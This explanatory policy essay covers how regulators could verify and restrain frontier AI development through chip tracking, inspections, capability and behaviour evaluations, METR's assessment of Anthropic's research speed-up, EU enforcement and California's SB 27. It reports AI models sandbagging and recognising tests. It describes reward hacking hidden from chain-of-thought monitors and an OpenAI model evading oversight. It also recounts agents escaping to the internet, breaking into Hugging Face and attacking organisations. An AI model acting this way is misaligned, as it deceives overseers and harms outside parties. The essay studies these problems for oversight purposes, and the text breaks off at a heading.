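**Repeated work.** The regulator could pick pieces of declared work at random and run them again. If 1% of the log entries were false, checking 300 entries would catch at least one false entry about 95% of the time, provided every check was reliable. This method depends very little on the operator's honesty, but it requires the developer's code and data. The computers that repeat the work must therefore be secure enough for the developer to trust and independent enough to satisfy the regulator. Scher and Thiergart list such shared facilities among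 the things governments would have to start building early. For a national regulator, a supervised room on the company's premises might be enough.

### Inspecting the sites

Inspectors can already visit data centres, count the chips, compare a random sample with the register and install cameras to make sure none leave between visits. States have accepted shared monitoring of this kind under nuclear weapons treaties. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, and this is the main reason for their optimism. The obstacle is persuading governments and companies to let the inspectors in.

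Embedded evaluators could do some of this work at a developer's own sites. They would be less useful at a rented data centre, where the owner may have dozens of other customers with their own confidential information.

Better hardware might reduce the number of visits. One design puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version for existing chips would take one to two years to develop, and another year to make and fit. But someone has to find a chip before fitting this hardware to it, so the design still depends on the register.

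### Looking for hidden sites

All these checks apply only to chips that the regulator has already found. It could start looking for others with satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. This was a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies can perhaps do better. But there is a convincing physical reason for the limit, since a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

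Electricity records have a similar problem, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily day and night, as data centres do, and some draw hundreds of megawatts. An operator can also hide the chips inside an existing factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can completely rule out a hidden site with even 100,000 chips, though one that large would be difficult to conceal.

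People may be a better source than pictures, because a big secret project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Small projects employ fewer people, so there are fewer who might reveal them. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory and use the search for secret data centres as a supplement.

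### When the same ability needs fewer chips

The calculations so far have assumed that training a model with a dangerous ability always takes 10^26 FLOP, but the efficiency gains that undermine compute thresholds keep reducing that amount. The table shows how many days it would take to train a model with an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP today, if that amount fell threefold each year and the chips stayed the same.

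| Chips | Today | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 289 | 96 | 32 | 11 |
| 5,000 | 579 | 193 | 64 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 2,894 | 965 | 322 | 107 |

The smallest site that satellites can reliably find has roughly 10,000 chips. After two years, a site that size could do in about a month what now takes 100,000 chips. After three years, a 5,000-chip site could do it in three weeks.

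Threefold a year is close to the best-known historical estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. The uncertainty range was wide, at about 1.8-fold to 5-fold. The number of chips needed for a month-long training run would fall from 100,000 to 10,000 in nearly four years at the slow end of that range, and in less than a year and a half at the fast end. Today's rate could lie outside the range, because developers now put much more effort into training models to reason, and AI is speeding up their research.

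The table tracks a fixed level of ability, however, and the frontier will have moved on. Leading developers use better methods to build stronger models, so they still want the biggest sites. Counting chips may therefore remain a good way to monitor the newest models, even as developers a few years behind escape notice. That might be enough to guard against recursive self-improvement, if only the leaders can attempt it, but not against models that help someone make a biological weapon, because that help is just as harmful when better models exist.

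A developer could also spread its chips across many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as much computing power as one with 100,000, and each would use only about 5 megawatts. Links between distant sites are slow, so the chips would spend more time waiting for data, but even at half the utilisation the run would take only 58 days. Training methods that exchange less data are making distributed training easier. A government secretly breaking a treaty might accept the delay, though a company in a commercial race has little reason to do so.

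A regulator could respond by covering smaller clusters. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Outside surveillance is almost useless at that size, so monitoring would depend on tracking the chips themselves.

### Models that spread without a large training run

Some developers can avoid training altogether by stealing a stronger model's parameters, or skip much of the computing through distillation. In distillation, they send the stronger model a great many questions and train their own model on the answers. The new model can pick up some of the original's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. A regulator that counted only computing power would see an unremarkable training run. The stronger model's owner has a better chance of noticing, because it can look for customers who ask suspiciously large numbers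 of questions.

Open-weight models spread abilities more widely, and legally. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its developer published the parameters a month earlier. Companies may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private.

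The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's October paper, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months for an earlier version, GLM-5.2. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the previous gap at six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

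The choice of test affects these figures. On Epoch AI's own index of general ability, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. Developers can also prepare their models for a public test, intentionally or not, so open-weight models may be further behind in ordinary use than on tests.

A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. An attacker who downloads such a model needs no training run and may need only a few chips, so the regulator has almost no computing power to measure.

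The lag does give a government some warning. If evaluators find a dangerous ability in a closed American model, officials may have three to seven months before anyone can download a similar model. They could use the time to repair software or tighten controls on dangerous biological materials, provided the developer tells them promptly.

### What one country can do

The United States is in a much better position than any other country to monitor AI development alone. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, against about 10% in China. An American regulator could register most of the chips, inspect most of the large data centres and supervise the companies with the strongest models. Scher and Thiergart accept that domestic regulation might be enough in the short term, if export controls preserved the American lead and companies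 protected their models extremely well against theft.

But a purely American system could not inspect Chinese projects, and the lag of about three months suggests they are not far behind. It could forbid American companies to publish a model's parameters, but could not recall copies that people abroad had already made. A smaller country has fewer chips to count, so its regulator would have to rely more on the conditions it set for selling AI to its citizens.

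### What verification between the US and China would need

A regulator can fine companies or take them to court, but two governments checking each other have no court above them, and each must expect the other to cheat if the reward looks large enough. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They think verification should aim to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. In the example above, a 29-day run would take about eight years.

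The US and China would probably have to begin by declaring their chips and letting foreign inspectors count them, including at data centres that do military or intelligence work. They would also need to monitor chip factories, in China as well as in Taiwan. Export controls currently help by keeping most chips in a few countries, so fewer governments have to agree. But China has little reason to help verify an arrangement that leaves it permanently short of chips. Access to more chips may be one of the few things the US could offer in return for inspections.

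Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. Chinese officials would suspect a backdoor in a secure processor designed by American engineers, and American officials would suspect the same of a Chinese design. To repeat each other's training work, the two countries would need a data centre that both believed could not leak secrets. Recording a cluster's traffic without a jointly trusted processor would avoid part of this problem. A limit on connection speeds might avoid more of it, since inspectors can measure a cable's speed without learning what the model is for.

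The agreements so far are much more modest. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI) and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

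Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a little more detail before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. After the meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) said the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails", which is a vague phrase. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes about AI chips and export controls continued. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on chips among the threats to the improvement in relations.

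An alert channel could be valuable if an AI system escaped and began attacking computers in both countries, because each government might otherwise blame the other. But it works only when a government knows about an incident and chooses to report it. The reported terms include no chip counts or inspections, so neither government can use them to find out what the other is building. Shared testing methods might at least help the two governments agree on what to look for.

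### Privacy and surveillance

A system that records who uses computing power, and for what, could be used for surveillance. A government might use customer checks to find out which companies, universities or political groups were doing work it disliked. Businesses would fear for their trade secrets, as developers do with embedded evaluators. Four of the eight treaty plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare go further than observation and include a way to switch chips off remotely. Foreign customers may hesitate to buy a chip that an American official can disable, and so may Americans who expect to disagree with a future government.

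Supporters can answer that the rules would apply only to specialised AI chips in large numbers. Hardly anyone rents 100,000 H100s for private reasons, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary graphics cards and processors out of their analysis. A regulator can also count chips, read an electricity meter or limit a connection without seeing anyone's data, and a chip that reports its location needs to reveal only its general area. Scher and Thiergart respond to the fear that central control of chips would restrict access to them by arguing that many people can share chips kept in a few places, as cloud customers already do.

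These answers work well while the threshold is high. At 16 H100s, the rules would cover university departments, hospitals and many ordinary companies, and inspectors could no longer say they were interested only in a few very large organizations. Falling compute requirements would push the threshold down toward that level, so monitoring would become more intrusive while becoming less effective. A law could limit the damage by requiring the regulator to delete customer records after a fixed time, get a court order before reading the content of anyone's work, and ask the legislature before lowering the threshold.

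## Judging whether a system is dangerous

A regulator can tell how big a training run is by counting chips, but it also has to judge whether the resulting model is dangerous. It can draw on four main kinds of evidence: capability evaluations, tests of how the model behaves, records of how staff use it, and the developer's written argument that it is safe. All four can be misleading, and AI has no accepted measures of risk comparable to those for nuclear reactors and banks, so even a regulator with complete access could misjudge the danger.

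### Testing what a model can do

In a capability evaluation, evaluators give a model a task that requires a dangerous ability, such as finding a flaw in software, and score the result. Success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, because a model that has done something once can probably do it again. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the evaluators may have written poor instructions, allowed too little computing power, or left out a tool that a determined criminal would add. The model may also have failed on purpose.

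Evaluators can avoid some of this by using easier tasks. A model that can't write a short program almost certainly can't run a research project, so its failure puts an upper limit on its abilities. This stops working once models pass nearly all the tasks. In June, METR (2026) described testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not set an upper limit without developing more hard tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success, and partly because its results fitted the existing trend. That judgement was reasonable, but it would have missed a sudden jump in an ability the tasks didn't cover.

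By September METR was relying mainly on Anthropic's own information. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a few tests of its own over ten business days. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

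### Testing how a model behaves

A model may be able to do something dangerous but never try. To find out, evaluators put it in situations where it could cheat, deceive someone or evade monitoring, and watch what it does. Rare behaviour is hard to rule out this way. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

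of such situations. If a company's agents faced a million of these situations a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 bad acts daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does at work.

A model may behave differently in testing than in use, because models sometimes recognise tests or respond to who seems to be asking. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models identical tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered supposed employees of AI companies more cautiously and reasoned for longer. An embedded evaluator working from a company account may therefore see more cautious behaviour than other users would. Older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the person, but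 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer reveal this.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample how models behave when they don't detect that they are being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Models also rarely have the chance to do something catastrophic during ordinary work, so a regulator could not rely on sampling alone.

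Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can check this reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the evaluation results were not misleading.

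But written reasoning is useful only while models write what they are actually doing. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found it effective for detecting misbehaviour but warned that changes in training might spoil it. Google has since supplied an example. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Google then measured the effect of such a penalty in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the company's full safety report:

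- Signs of reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) rose by 26%.
- Words about hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning increased about fourfold. Anyone who counted only the suspicious words would have seen a big improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

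Anthropic has had similar accidents. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning), argues that such accidents could make intentional misbehaviour look like a mistake, and that later models might inherit the habit. The technology news site TNW (2026) reported that when OpenAI's Astra model tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A regulator that relies on written reasoning should therefore ask how the developer trained that reasoning.

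### Records of internal use

Records of a model's daily work are less artificial than tests. Logs can show what agents did, how often they got round a restriction and whether anyone responded. They are less useful for measuring the danger from faster research, because most of them count activity rather than research progress. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Assuming each line was as good as before, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

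Asking a developer's staff whether its system is dangerous isn't much better. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on later evidence, including its own tests, and called the evidence in the report inadequate.

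### The developer's written argument

A safety argument sets out why the developer thinks its models won't cause a disaster. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about misaligned models, including that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes. It had Claude review the assessment too, but this review is of limited value because the assessment is meant to help decide whether Claude can be trusted.

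Numbered claims help a reviewer find the weakest step, but the developer decides which steps to include. METR thought the February argument had left out a step, because AI could greatly speed up research well before it automated all of it. A reviewer who sees only the document can test its logic but not most of its facts. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the document alone in October and described their review as relatively lightweight.

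A well-constructed safety argument can also depend on a safeguard that isn't working. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A regulator should probably treat a safety argument as a list of claims to check, starting with those that would do the most damage if they were false.

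### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 500 are dangerous and 9,500 are safe. The test flags 450 of the dangerous models and 950 of the safe ones, so the share of flagged models that are dangerous is

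450 ÷ (450 + 950) ≈ 32%.

The test clears the other 8,600 models, including 50 dangerous ones, or about 0.6%.

A rule that blocked every flagged model would therefore stop about two safe models for each dangerous one. This may be justified if blocking means a few weeks of further checks and the danger is a catastrophe, but a permanent ban would be hard to defend. The rule would also let some dangerous models through. A regulator that saw 40 new models a year would expect two to be dangerous, and would miss one about every five years.

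A second test might help. The table shows the result for the same 10,000 models if the two tests are equally accurate.

| Rule | Dangerous models blocked, of 500 | Safe models blocked, of 9,500 | Share of blocked models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Block if both tests flag the model, with independent errors | 405 | 95 | 81% |
| Block if either test flags it, with independent errors | 495 | 1,805 | 22% |
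| Two tests that always make the same errors | 450 | 950 | 32% |

If two tests make independent errors, a regulator can combine them to get far fewer false alarms or far fewer misses, but not both. If they make the same errors, the second test adds nothing. AI tests are likely to share many errors, because a model that recognises one test may well recognise the next. A safe model with an alarming style of reasoning would also tend to trigger false alarms on both. A regulator would do better to follow a test with a different kind of evidence, such as records of the model's real work.

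Continuous monitoring makes false alarms a bigger problem. If a regulator ran this test, with its 10% false alarm rate, on a safe model every month, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. Automatic alarms would have to be much more accurate than this. Otherwise, a first alarm should only prompt a closer look.

These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones. Doctors can check a test on patients whose illness they later confirm, but evaluators have no collection of frontier models known to be dangerous. Researchers can train models with deliberate flaws and see whether a test finds the flaws, though planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise unnoticed. The proportion of dangerous models matters just as much. With the same test, about 8% of flagged models would be dangerous if 1% of all models were,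 and about 69% if 20% were.

### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment is directly relevant to recursive self-improvement and is the best example so far of what a well-informed outsider can learn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves.

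Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Progress on these tasks may not carry over to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

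The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about the method. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been rather slow before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look larger.

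The unreleased models were important to the finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that they make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. One could still argue this from the public models alone, so a regulator that waited for releases would have noticed the change later, if at all.

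METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People who feel faster may still have to wait for training runs to finish, so research as a whole may speed up by less.

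In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it plausible that researchers' work must speed up about tenfold to double the overall rate of AI progress. In a simple model, better algorithms and more computing once contributed equally to progress, and computing keeps growing as before, so algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If finding those algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and computing for experiments, the work must speed up by the square of three, or ninefold. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 because the easiest ideas run out. Different assumptions would give quite different answers. Cotra also had no part in METR's assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

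That evidence might have settled some of these disputes, though perhaps fewer than one would hope. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. It seems to have included an analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take most of this on trust, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

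METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the change. The public version said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider with access can do this kind of check very well. METR could see that the public wording was less worrying than the private evidence without knowing the true rate.

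The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thought it already had. Because the estimates vary so widely, a company could defend a claim to be on either side of the threshold for months.

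Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it. Google may be behind, or the two companies may be measuring different things. A regulator could find out by making both use the same method.

### What reactors and banks have that AI lacks

Nuclear regulators share a measure of serious danger, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year of a reactor's operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about one accident in 10,000 years. Engineers estimate the figure by listing the failures that could combine to cause an accident, such as a loss of power followed by the failure of a backup generator, and working out how likely each combination is. Many of the probabilities come from records of how real equipment has performed.

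Bank supervisors compare a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, with its assets weighted by risk. The international minimum for total capital is 8% of those weighted assets, and most banks must hold more. Supervisors can also compare some of a bank's predictions with what happened. If a bank's model estimates the daily loss that its trading should exceed only 1% of the time, actual losses should exceed that estimate on two or three of 250 trading days. If they exceed it on ten or more, supervisors presume that the model is faulty.

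These measures can fail badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could meet their capital requirements while holding mortgage securities that were much riskier than the rules assumed. But a shared measure at least lets a regulator compare firms, notice trends and learn from its mistakes.

AI regulators have no agreed event to count and no long record of similar systems, since a new model may differ a good deal from one released six months before. A model might also behave better during an inspection than in normal use. Regulators could start by counting how many times agents get around a restriction per million tasks, using the same definition at every company. This rate would not give the probability of a catastrophe, and a company with better monitoring might look worse because it caught more cases.

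### Whether auditors can keep up

Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. Chiodo calls Amodei's plan to have outsiders confirm a slowdown "extremely naive", and argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Chiodo also thinks a million documents are useless to auditors who can't question the people who wrote them. By Chiodo's criteria, METR's two and a half people were far too few, though they did conduct interviews.

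The assessment gives some support to both sides. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Some of the best-informed outsiders had therefore greatly underestimated the acceleration, but eleven weeks with internal data let METR largely catch up. However, METR's summaries for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were only twelve weeks apart, so an auditor who started from scratch with each model would barely finish before the next one arrived.

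## Stopping or slowing a project in time

A regulator that thinks a project is dangerous needs the legal power to intervene and must use it before anyone gets hurt. In December 2026 the European Union could fine AI developers and keep their models off its market, while American states could do little more than fine them. Neither had a clear power to halt a training run or to limit how fast a company improved its models. Bills introduced in California that month would allow both, but a regulator that relied on quarterly reports would often act too late.

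### Which powers exist

| Power | In force in the US or EU | Where proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine the developer | EU and California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | SB 27 would add daily fines |
| Order it to fix a problem | EU | AB 1 |
| Block or withdraw a release | EU, for its own market | AB 1, Amodei's plan |
| Halt training or internal use | No clear power | AB 1, Amodei's plan |
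| Limit the speed of development | None, though Anthropic has a voluntary 14-day wait | SB 27, Amodei's plan |

Fines are the most common enforcement power and often the weakest. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. At $2 per chip-hour, running 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of about five hours of computing. A fine also comes after the violation, so it prevents harm only if the threat of it deters companies.

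Halting a training run is technically easy because developers save checkpoints as they go and can resume from them later. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in September to strengthen its safeguards, after an internal model had used a network fault to reach the internet. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost about $144 million, though a halt would cost less if the company used the chips to serve customers. That is expensive for a false alarm but small next to the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. An order to halt training would also have to cover the saved checkpoints, because staff could otherwise keep using the model. The order would not stop copies that had already escaped.

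### The European Union's first cases

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

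The Commission's leverage comes from the European market, because few large developers would want to lose their customers there. It can't send officials to switch off a data centre in Texas, and it has less leverage over a model that a company only uses internally, because there are no sales to block.

The first cases under the EU's AI rules concern incidents during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and requested more. It asked, among other things, whether the attacks had affected any organisation in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*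 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the office was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Both companies may argue that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, which supports OpenAI's case. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but OpenAI had not meant its test to reach the real world. According to Stanciuc, the Commission thinks the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the Act applies that broadly.

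The exemption makes sense for a model that affects nobody outside the laboratory, but it is harder to defend once the model has attacked another company. Even so, if the lawyers who read the Act narrowly are right, the EU would have to amend it before regulating the stage of development that worries people most.

### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over enough computers to do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks, but that an extra year or two would be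 much more useful now that researchers can learn about both from current models.

The November essay turned this into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article, sets them out:

1. **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess a frontier model when it started training or internal use, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
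2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to host them, as banks host some of their supervisors.
4. **A speed limit.** A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Above certain levels of capability, a developer could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

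Anthropic has begun with a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to research how to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

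Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them if a competitor pulled ahead. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and rivals. That pressure is the best argument for making the wait a legal requirement, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals.

How much a wait slows development depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the next model takes 90 days to build with the newest model's help, and researchers work half as fast without it. During a 60-day wait they do 30 days' worth of work, which leaves 60 days' worth, so the next model takes 120 days. The table also shows the result if researchers work at a tenth of the speed without the newest model.

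| Length of wait | Days to build the next model, if the newest one doubles research speed | If it speeds research up tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| 14 days | 97 | 103 |
| 60 days | 120 | 144 |
| 90 days | 135 | 171 |

A wait slows a developer only a little while AI is a modest help to researchers, and much more when AI does most of the work. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement is coming should therefore not expect the rule to cause much delay. A developer could reduce the delay by setting aside work that doesn't need the newest model and doing it during the wait.

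### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, would limit the speed of development in two ways from 1 April 2027. It would cap the share of a developer's computing power that could go to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also impose a wait like Amodei's. For a time after last changing a model's parameters, a developer could only train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. Any further training would restart the wait, even if the model had already completed one.

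Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but still find many problems with it. The limits would apply to companies that had spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) describes the targets as the five fastest-moving laboratories. Whether the bill has any effect will depend largely on the percentage for the cap and the length of the wait, which it does not yet specify.

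A cap on the percentage of computing used for research works immediately but weakens as a company adds computing. If a developer uses 60% of its computing for research and the cap is 30%, its research computing halves. If its total computing then doubles in a year, its research computing returns to the original level. California's emergency office, OES, would therefore adjust the cap every quarter, according to Focal News. From July 2027, the office could also limit progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing for safety.

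A minimum share of computing for safety research is hard to enforce because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the SB 27 analysis, earlier suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies be made to publish most of the code and results from this research. A company that used its safety share to make its models more capable would then share the improvements with its competitors. In the group's example, at least 70% of computing goes to serving customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else.

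The more serious weaknesses of SB 27 are these:

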